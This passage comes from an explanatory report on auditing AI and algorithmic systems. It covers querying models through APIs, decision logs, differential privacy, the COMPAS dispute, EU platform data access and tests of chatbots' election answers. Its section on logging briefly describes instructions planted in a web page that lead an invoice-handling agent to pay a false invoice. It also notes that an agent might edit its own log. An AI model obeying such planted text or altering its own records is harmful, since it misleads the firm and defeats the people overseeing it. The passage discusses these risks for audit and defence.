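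A model may also react to a particular name rather than to the group that name is meant to represent. The model gemma3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale than that of a White man named Greg Baker. When the White man was named Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. A test with Greg Baker as its only White man could have mistaken a reaction to one name for an effect of race.

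Repeating the same cases also gave Young and Matthews only limited evidence. Their first study had up to 60 pairs for each comparison, but these came from only six medical cases. All six cases would lean the same way by chance about 3% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence when a study makes many comparisons. For the second study, they added 50 cases written by a clinician.

### Choosing the next question from the last answer

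An examiner can also choose each input based on earlier answers. Suppose the examiner wants to find how much debt the bank from the earlier example accepts from applicants who have missed one payment. The bank refuses an invented applicant who spends 50% of income on debt, lends to one at 25% and another at 37.5%, and refuses one at 43.75%. Each query halves the range in which the limit can lie, so ten queries are enough to place it at 40.7%, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

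For applicants with no missed payments, the same search finds a limit of 80.7%. One missed payment therefore counts as much as 40 percentage points of debt share. The examiner has found the ratio between the model's two weights, 0.8 and 2, without seeing either. With enough queries, outsiders can sometimes copy a whole model, so companies have a reason to limit the number of queries.

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) applies the idea to software agents that make and carry out plans. A program gives the agent a plan to run in a simulator, then records the number of steps that succeed and the final situation. Even with two actions and five relevant facts, the agent could be following any of about 280 million sets of rules. To narrow these down, the program looks for a plan on which two simplified descriptions of the agent predict different outcomes. If a description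 predicts wrongly, the program rules it out, along with all the more detailed descriptions that build on it. The method is certain to find the right rules if the vocabulary supplied by the user can express them, which is unlikely for a large language model.

An AI system can choose the queries too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 altered copies with one flaw each, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then examined all 32 models three times by writing code to query them. It saw only their predictions, in a form equivalent to probabilities.

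GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treat the 72 runs as only 24 independent results. A script they had written to look for these kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the kinds of problem to report, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect an unexpected one.

It also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small. About 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model.

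A search like this can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how common the failure is, because the examiner went looking for it. Estimating how often it occurs takes a fresh random sample. Cen and Alur note that choosing inputs during a test makes it more powerful, but warn that the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold when examiners reuse data or run many tests. An examiner who runs 36 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair system has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm.

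### Settings that limit a test

The settings that an API offers also affect what an examiner can learn. Young and Matthews collected their answers in November 2026, mostly through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The table shows what they found for five models. They reached the last one through another service, Ollama Cloud. The first three are small, inexpensive models, not their developers' strongest. A seed is a number that should make a model's random choices repeatable, and precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight.

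| Model | Served by | Seed | Precision | Cost of 3,120 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Accepted | Not disclosed | $0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Google Vertex | Not accepted | Not disclosed | $2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Google AI Studio | Accepted | Not disclosed | $0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without reasoning | DeepInfra | Accepted | 8-bit | $0.17 |
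| Beam (Reflection AI) | Ollama Cloud | No effect | Not disclosed | Free |

Companies can change the model behind an API without notice, so Young and Matthews recorded the time of every request. They also told OpenRouter to use only one company's servers for each model, since it may otherwise switch to another company's.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Vohra and Ravikiran set it to zero, which should remove the randomness, but two of the APIs they used still added variation they could not control. GPT-4.1 mini also accepted a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but using the same seed did not noticeably make its answers more consistent.

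**Output probabilities.** Probabilities let an examiner see small effects, but they also give a company another way to choose which results to count. Of the three face APIs tested in 2017, only IBM's returned a confidence score. IBM later ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only labels with a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

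Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If the API returns this text, it may suggest what to test next. Turning reasoning on can also change the answers. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered patients opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often, and the same number of requests cost $1.80 instead of $0.17. Young and Matthews could not turn off Beam's reasoning.

**Instructions and filters.** Young and Matthews sent no system instructions. A hospital that adds its own is using a different system, so their results may not apply to it. Some APIs also have filters around the model. Unless the API reports when a filter has acted, an examiner can't tell whether the filter or the model refused a request.

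**Rate limits and price.** Short answers are cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 responses through OpenRouter, and three million would cost about $630 at GPT-4.1 mini's price. Time may be the bigger obstacle, because three million requests would take six weeks at 50 a minute, and the company might replace the model before the test was over. Someone would also have to decide which answers were failures.

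### An audit of hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran used many of these methods to test whether the form of a question changes how biased a model appears. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

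The researchers took 12 invented profiles in each field and combined each with 40 names that signalled race and gender. They then sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with published weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Some requests asked for a rating from 1 to 5, some for a yes-or-no decision and some for a ranking of four candidates. Before collecting any data, they fixed as their main question whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed direction between the formats.

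They found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models approved Black and White applicants at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher, about half the advantage in the charitable-aid study.

A result like this means little if the test could not have detected a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the biggest in the charitable-aid study. In lending and triage, they could neither detect nor rule out a penalty of that size. The results also cover only five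 models and short prompts, with names as the only sign of race, so they don't establish that any product is fair.

When the four candidates were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. These ties don't show that the models were fair, because the models also declared a tie every time the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each quality level. In these rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial group's names.

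One of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra checks almost produced a false finding. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points behind. But the Black names in the subset happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

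## Databases and records: examining what a system has already done

Examiners need records to find out how many real people a system turned away last year, what happened to them, or how an old version that nobody can run any more behaved. A test through an API shows only how the system treats invented cases today.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows what an investigation of past behaviour can reveal. It reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. An outsider could have submitted made-up scams to find out how often Meta's checks miss them, but that test would not have shown how many real ones got through or how many people saw them.

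Records are especially useful when a system's behaviour depends on its users. In *Outside the Black Box*, Leerssen (2024) describes how social media feeds respond to what people do and in turn change their habits, so that even the operator can't fully predict the result. Leerssen therefore takes up Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann's proposal for "observability", which would give outsiders continuous access to data on what platforms do and the effects. Rieder and Hofmann prefer this to explanations of the algorithm.

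However, records cover only the cases that came up. If nobody over 90 has ever applied to the bank for a loan, its files contain nothing about how it would treat such an applicant, whereas an examiner with API access could submit an invented application. The organisation being examined has also usually written the records itself.

### Five kinds of record

*Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, surveys past investigations and finds that many of the most notable ones used no advanced methods. Reporters and advocates looked at a system's purpose, policies, inputs and outputs. But people can't investigate a government system they have never heard of, and Rieke and colleagues report that even a system's existence and purpose often remain hidden. A public register of systems in use would disclose both, but little else.

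| Record | What it might contain at the bank | What an examiner can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Past loans used to build the model, and others used to check it | What the model could have learned, and how accurate it was before launch | How the bank treats applicants now |
| Decision records | Each applicant's details, the decision and any later repayments | Who got loans, and how the loans turned out | How the system reached each decision |
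| Running logs | Each step the software took, with versions and times | How one particular decision came about | Whether the decision was fair |
| Public register | The system's name, purpose and owner | Whether the system exists, and who answers for it | How well it works |
| Incident records | Complaints, errors and accidents | What has gone wrong at least once | How often it goes wrong |

An examiner with the training and test data can check whether any loans appear in both. If they do, the bank's accuracy figure partly measures memorization of old cases. Incident records rarely include the total number of uses, so an examiner can't tell whether forty complaints about wrongful refusals came from 500 applications or 500,000.

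### Reconstructing a decision

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "traceability" for the question of what information people need to investigate a system's behaviour. The system has to record this information consistently while it runs, because nobody can explain its behaviour afterwards without the right data.

Suppose that the applicant from the earlier example, who had missed one payment and spent half their income on debt, complains a year after the refusal. To reconstruct the decision, an examiner needs a log with seven things in it:

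- **The input**, as the model received it. If the applicant has since cut the debt share to 20%, today's credit file gives a risk of 14%, and the refusal looks like a mistake.
- **The output**, here a risk of 23% and the word "refused".
- **The model version.** Had the bank since lowered the weight on missed payments from 0.8 to 0.5, the current model would give 18%, which is under the limit.
- **The instructions and settings in force**, such as the 20% limit. For a chatbot, these include the operator's standing instructions and the filters.
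- **Tool calls**, meaning each request the system made to other software and what came back. The credit agency may have sent another person's history.
- **The time**, which fixes the order of events and the policy that applied.
- **Human action.** A clerk may have followed the score, overruled it or never looked at it.

If the bank has also kept the old model, the examiner can run it on the logged input and check whether it returns 23%. A version number is of little use if the bank has deleted that version. A language model may give a different answer on a rerun even when the log is accurate, so the log has to include the model's original answer. The examiner can then rerun the request a few hundred times to find out whether that answer was typical or rare.

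The log for an AI agent has to be longer because the agent's later actions depend on what it encountered earlier. For example, an agent that handles a firm's invoices might pay a false one after reading an email, opening a web page, and asking a second agent to check the supplier. The page may have changed since, or someone may have planted instructions in it, so the log has to include the page as the agent read it. The log should also include anything the agent remembered from earlier sessions, its messages to and from the second agent, any approval a person gave, and a record of whose account and permissions the first agent used. The bank's confirmation is better evidence of the payment than the agent's statement that it paid.

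Software outside an agent's control should write the agent's log, because an agent that can edit files might be able to edit its own record. Where several agents work together, their logs must use the same clock and the same way of identifying each agent. In an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, one agent's log could include an instruction from another agent with no indication of why that agent sent it.

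How long the operator keeps a log also matters. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep the logs of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, for at least six months unless other laws require something different. Six months may be enough to settle a complaint about a refusal, but it's too short to learn whether borrowers repay.

### Three ways to open a database

The holder of a database can give an examiner a full copy. The examiner can then run any analysis, link the data to other sources and pass it to colleagues who want to check the work. But the holder can't take the copy back, and removing names doesn't always protect people, since a birth date and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

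Under supervised access, the examiner works on the holder's premises or on a secure server, and takes away only results that someone has checked. This protects individuals better, but it also lets whoever runs the server see the examiner's questions. That is a risk when the company under examination runs the server, as Meta did when Japanese regulators searched its archive.

The most restrictive arrangement is an interface that returns only aggregates, such as counts and averages. It sounds safe, but two harmless averages can reveal one person's value. Suppose the bank's interface reports that the 40 applicants from one village had an average risk score of 22%, and that the 39 of them under the age of 70 had an average of 21%. Anyone can then work out the score of the one older applicant:

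40 × 22 − 39 × 21 = 880 − 819 = 61%

A neighbour who can identify that person now knows that the bank considers them a bad risk. A rule against answering questions about fewer than ten people would not have prevented this, because both averages cover far more people than that.

Noise makes this harder. If the interface adds a random error to each average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the village's average is still roughly right. But the subtraction multiplies the two errors by 40 and 39, so the estimate for the older applicant has a standard deviation of √(40² + 39²), or about 56 points, and is worthless. An examiner could reduce this error to 5.6 points by asking both questions a hundred times and averaging the answers. To prevent this, the interface has to give the same noisy answer each time a question is repeated, or limit the number of questions.

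In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith gave the idea an exact form, now known as differential privacy. A method meets their standard if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any possible result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. When questions are answered separately, their values of ε add up, so the database's owner can set a total and stop answering once it is used up. For a score between 0 and 100, one person can shift the average of n people by at most 100/n points. One standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

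√2 × 100 / (n × ε)

With ε = 1, the noise is 3.5 points for a group of 40 and 0.035 points for a group of 4,000, so it barely affects results for a large group but can greatly distort those for a small one. If the bank scored 40 applicants from a minority five points worse than 40 others, the noise in the difference would be as large as the difference itself. Small minorities are often the people an audit is meant to protect, so an examiner who studies them may need supervised access.

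### What approval rates cannot settle

Even a full copy of the decision records may not show whether a system applies the same rule to every group. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 45% of 1,000 applicants from group B. It may be applying one rule to groups whose finances differ, or different rules to groups whose finances are alike. The table gives an example of each case, with applicants sorted into financially strong and weak.

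| | Strong applicants approved | Weak applicants approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, group A | 525 of 700 (75%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 600 |
| One rule, group B | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 600 (25%) | 450 |
| Two rules, group A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 |
| Two rules, group B | 325 of 500 (65%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | 450 |

To tell these apart, the examiner needs the facts the lender had about each applicant, such as income, debts, payment history and the size of the loan. Paired queries would be a more direct test, if the lender allowed them. But equal treatment of equally strong applicants doesn't prove that the lender is fair, because its definition of "strong" may be flawed. For example, people whom earlier lenders turned away have had less chance to build a good credit history. The files also omit anyone whom a branch clerk talked out of applying.

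The examiner might next ask whether the lender's predictions were right. The records allow only a partial check, because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved. Suppose 8% of approved borrowers in each group defaulted. In group A, 552 people repaid, 48 defaulted, and nobody knows what the 400 refused applicants would have done. If all 400 would have defaulted, 55% of the group was creditworthy, and if all would have repaid, 95% was. For group B the range is 41% to 96%, so the records don't show which group was more creditworthy.

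The refused applicants care most about the share of creditworthy people whom the lender turned away. That share could be anything from 0 to 42% in group A and from 0 to 57% in group B. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

The lender could narrow them by approving a random sample of the applications it would normally refuse and waiting to see who repays. That costs money, since many of these borrowers may default. Using credit agencies' files on refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere is cheaper, but those applicants are probably better risks than those every lender refused.

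### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known examination of this type is ProPublica's study of the COMPAS reoffending scores. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and two colleagues published it as *Machine Bias* in May 2016 without running the software. Through a public records request, they got two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, covering more than 18,000 people. They kept the roughly 11,800 people scored before trial, downloaded criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. About 4% of the 400 matches they checked were wrong.

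The reporters counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They left out anyone without a new arrest who had spent less than two years out of custody, since a person in prison has little chance of being arrested again. The table shows their results for Black and White defendants. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
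|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as White defendants who were not arrested again to have had a higher-risk score, and White defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black defendants who were to have had a low one. Northpointe, the developer, replied in July 2016 that a judge who sees a score doesn't yet know what the defendant will do, and pointed out that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either race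 (bottom row).

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Researchers soon proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both at once. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the relationship

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that is arrested again, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates (the two middle rows), and PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right (the bottom row). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must also differ.

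Suppose a tool gives a higher-risk rating to 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its higher-risk ratings are right, whatever the defendant's race. At Broward's rearrest rates, 514 of 1,000 Black defendants will be arrested again. The tool flags 308 of them. Since they make up 60% of everyone it flags, it also flags about 206 of the 486 who will not be arrested again, or 42%. For 1,000 White defendants, the same calculation gives 158 of 606, or 26%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in general. A tool's ratings can be equally accurate for both groups and have equal error rates only if the groups have the same rearrest rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

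More records could not have settled which measure of fairness a court should use. The records also contained arrests rather than crimes, a weakness that neither measure corrects. If police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same conduct, the arrest rates in the top row exaggerate the difference in behaviour.

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had applied the two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many people who were arrested again. Correcting the error lowered the overall rate of new arrests from 45% to 36% but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its case.

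### Europe's platform databases

The reporters in Florida could use a public records law because a public body held the scores. Social media companies are private, so researchers have long depended on their goodwill, which has become less reliable. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later.

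The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaces some of this goodwill with legal duties. The strictest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026. It counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services. Companies on the list must publish an archive of the advertisements they show and give researchers access to data. Online platforms, though not search engines, must also report their moderation decisions to a public database.

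**Advertisements.** Each archive must be searchable and contain the advertisement, who paid for it, the main criteria for targeting it and how many people it reached. Entries must stay up for a year after the advertisement last ran. Amazon won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that order. Peers reports that pornography sites asked for similar orders and failed to get them.

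In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. X's advertising archive was slow to use and left out the content and topic of advertisements and the legal entity that paid for them. X also misleadingly used blue checkmarks to denote certified accounts (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The third breach concerned researchers' access to data.

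**Moderation decisions.** When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user reasons and send a copy to the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission (2025) describes the database as nearly real-time, with a dashboard, a research API and free software for analysis. It is close to the full-copy arrangement, and anyone can use it. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data.

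The entries record the type of content, the grounds for the decision and whether the platform used automation, but not the post itself. An examiner can measure how often and how quickly a platform removes material as hate speech, but can't judge whether a given post was hate speech. The database also omits harmful posts that the platform left up.

**Public data for researchers.** Article 40 of the Act gives researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, two further routes to data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, in a form that a computer can process. The company therefore decides which researchers may examine it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data among the early problems.

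In its decision against X, the Commission objected to narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not use prices to restrict access, refuse people because of their affiliation or location, or forbid scraping by contract. X has appealed the fine. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

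Researchers can also go to court. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, sued X in Berlin for access to its data. It lost at first because the court thought the case belonged in Ireland, where X has its European base, but won on appeal. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* explains that the ruling recognises access to public data as a right that researchers can enforce in the country where they are based.

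Other companies dispute what the rules require of them. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had also failed to give researchers adequate access. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports TikTok's reply that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law. Meta insisted that its tools met the requirements. At the end of November 2026, Meta settled two parts of its case with binding commitments, but these concerned users' reports of illegal content and their complaints, not researchers' access to data. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in other areas.

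**Non-public data.** Paragraph 4 covers material such as recommendation histories and internal documents. A national regulator, not the company, decides who gets it. For most of the large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because their European headquarters are there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria, including affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. Journalists who don't belong to a research organisation can't use this route.

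On 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its application portal, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. Their application was refused on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not shown that their data security was good enough or that they needed all the data and periods they requested. They had also not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be non-binding.

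Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and conclude that an application needs lawyers and security officers from the start. But two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so less experienced teams will probably find it even harder.

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 data access requests and that none had yet obtained data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that no request had been approved by mid-September.

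Applicants also have to guess what to ask for. The Act obliges platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these superficial. The Act also does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymous and predefined datasets. That reading would turn a right to non-public records into something closer to the bank's interface of averages. If a request succeeds, the contract will probably bar the team from sharing the data, so other researchers could not check the findings as Barenstein checked ProPublica's. Weller advised researchers to combine official access with scraping and with data that users donate from their own accounts.

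## Testing the deployed product by using it

Scraping and donated data, the two methods Weller recommended, capture what ordinary people see on their screens. An examiner can also open an account and use the product as a customer would, without the operator's cooperation or knowledge.

The operator's instructions and filters affect what a chatbot's customers see, and so do its web search, its memory of earlier conversations, and the links and warnings on the page. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people also change how they use a product after its launch, and that teachers planning lessons use the same model very differently from programmers.

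Search alone can introduce errors that a test of the model would not catch. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls, a firm that had published its first poll in June, admitted to fabricating its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm's numbers appeared in 869 answers in a large collection of seven AI products' answers about the US midterm elections. All but 72 of the 869 cited at least one of eight websites that compile polls. Copilot repeated the numbers 298 times and Gemini 13 times. An examiner who tested the same models with search switched off would probably have missed these errors.

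### Accounts, testers and donated conversations

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to audit an online platform. An examiner can read the code, ask users what they have seen, collect pages automatically, run invented accounts (sock puppets), or recruit real people to carry out set tasks. Only reading the code requires material from inside the company. Examiners can now also hold a long conversation with a chatbot to see how the exchange develops.

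Examiners can use invented accounts to control the user history a product responds to. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with such accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They gave accounts a partisan history by having them watch videos that favoured one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024, and those with a Republican history received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than those with a Democratic one. But real people have friends on the app, skip videos and watch videos unrelated to politics, so TikTok's response to consistently partisan viewing may differ from what a typical Republican or Democrat saw.

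With a chatbot, the examiner can state the user's profile in the question. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment in which AI models advised 36,300 invented voters, in Japanese, on which party to support. Changing a voter's view on one policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, more than any other factor did. The experiment covers only people who list their views for the chatbot, so it doesn't show what a chatbot would recommend to someone whose views it had picked up over months of conversation.

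The effect of an account's history can also be confused with the effect of the test date. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compared Google's AI answers in a private browser window with its answers to an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Around 2 February, in the middle of the study, Google began to replace its written answers about elections with lists of links. The researchers collected all 79 of the sceptical account's answers after the change began, and every one was a list. The private window still received written answers on a few later days. Google may have treated the two differently, or the researchers may have used them at different times. They could have told these explanations apart by asking both the same question at the same moment.

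States United then asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The answer mentioned accuracy and making AI search easier to monetize. That answer is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model can produce a plausible reason without information about the company's decision.

Matched testers avoid the problem of timing because they ask for the same thing at the same time. The method resembles the paired résumés in the 2004 study of employers, but it uses real people. In a related 2025 test organised by Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, 437 volunteers in four American cities looked up the same groceries from the same shops on the delivery service Instacart. Nearly three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. Instacart replied that the prices came from random experiments and did not depend on shoppers' personal data, and it ended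 the experiments that December. The test showed that prices differed, but checking Instacart's explanation would have required many pairs of shoppers matched on everything except, say, income. People are also hard to match exactly, and testers who know a study's purpose may behave differently.

Automated collection is cheaper. A program opens the same pages repeatedly and saves what appears, which makes it practical to collect hundreds of thousands of answers. However, the program often has no account or history, so it gets the page a new visitor would get. The operator may also recognise and block it. If the program saves only the text of each answer, it will miss any warning shown beside it.

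Donated records come from real use, but people choose whether to donate them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Researchers could not have obtained conversations like these by using invented accounts. But many of the donors came from a support group for people with such experiences, so the study can't show how common these conversations are among users in general.

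The operator can answer that kind of question much more easily. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. At that rate, 1,000 volunteers each donating 50 conversations would supply only about five such requests. Donated records are therefore a poor way to study rare uses unless the examiner looks for donors who have had the relevant experience, as Moore and colleagues did.

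Examiners who can't find donors can create long conversations themselves. Single questions may not be enough. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable, a chatbot with an independent 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn would give at least one in about 40% of conversations with 50 replies.

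A skilled person can steer a test conversation, but the work is slow, and two people will do it differently. An AI model can hold thousands of these conversations. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model play the user and simulate the tools, while another scores the transcript. Simulated users may write more clearly than real ones and give up less easily, so the results depend on who wrote their instructions and which model plays them. Petri also normally reaches models through APIs, without the memory and filters of a consumer product.

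### Two tests of voting information

US voting rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, and a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong can prevent someone from voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions with advice from current and former election officials, and 5 leading questions about disputed claims. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 400 per model.

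The researchers used official sources to work out a complete answer to every ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible errors in the replies, and seven analysts scored the replies. In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, and 12% were wrong or outdated. The rest were mostly correct but left out something a voter might need. Muse Spark, the model in Meta's chatbot, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, only 55% of replies were accurate and complete. The models handled the leading questions better, and none endorsed a misleading claim more than 4% of the time.

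OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its replies accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. But the researchers did not test every model the same way. They reached five of the models through an API, with web search on and the location set to the relevant state. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts opened new accounts, made their connections appear to come from each state, and typed the questions by hand. They used a command to clear the chatbot's memory after each question, but could not tell whether it fully worked. Muse Spark was therefore the only model tested as a consumer would use it. De la Fuente and colleagues say that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others, and that the APIs may lack election safeguards found in the consumer products.

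That possibility became a public dispute in the autumn. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a firm called Dewey Digital to monitor ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The Wedgewood answers came from this project. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions cover things many people want to know, though people may phrase them differently to a chatbot.

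In an October sample of answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When asked in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error message or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

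NPR reported the companies' replies in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's objection was plausible. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recounts that in 2024 the company announced a trial in which a pop-up in the Claude chatbot would direct American users who asked about elections to a voting information site. Software that sends questions to an API never displays such a pop-up. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* adds that Anthropic and Meta had both said their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs.

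But the objection doesn't account for the errors. A pop-up can help a voter who has received a wrong deadline, but it doesn't correct the answer, and the test counted errors in the answers. Safeguards that change the answer, such as instructions to search an official site first, could have lowered the error rate. If so, the web version should have done clearly better, and the nonprofit says it didn't. The strength of that reply depends on how many web answers the nonprofit checked. If it checked only 50, an observed error rate of one in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 46%.

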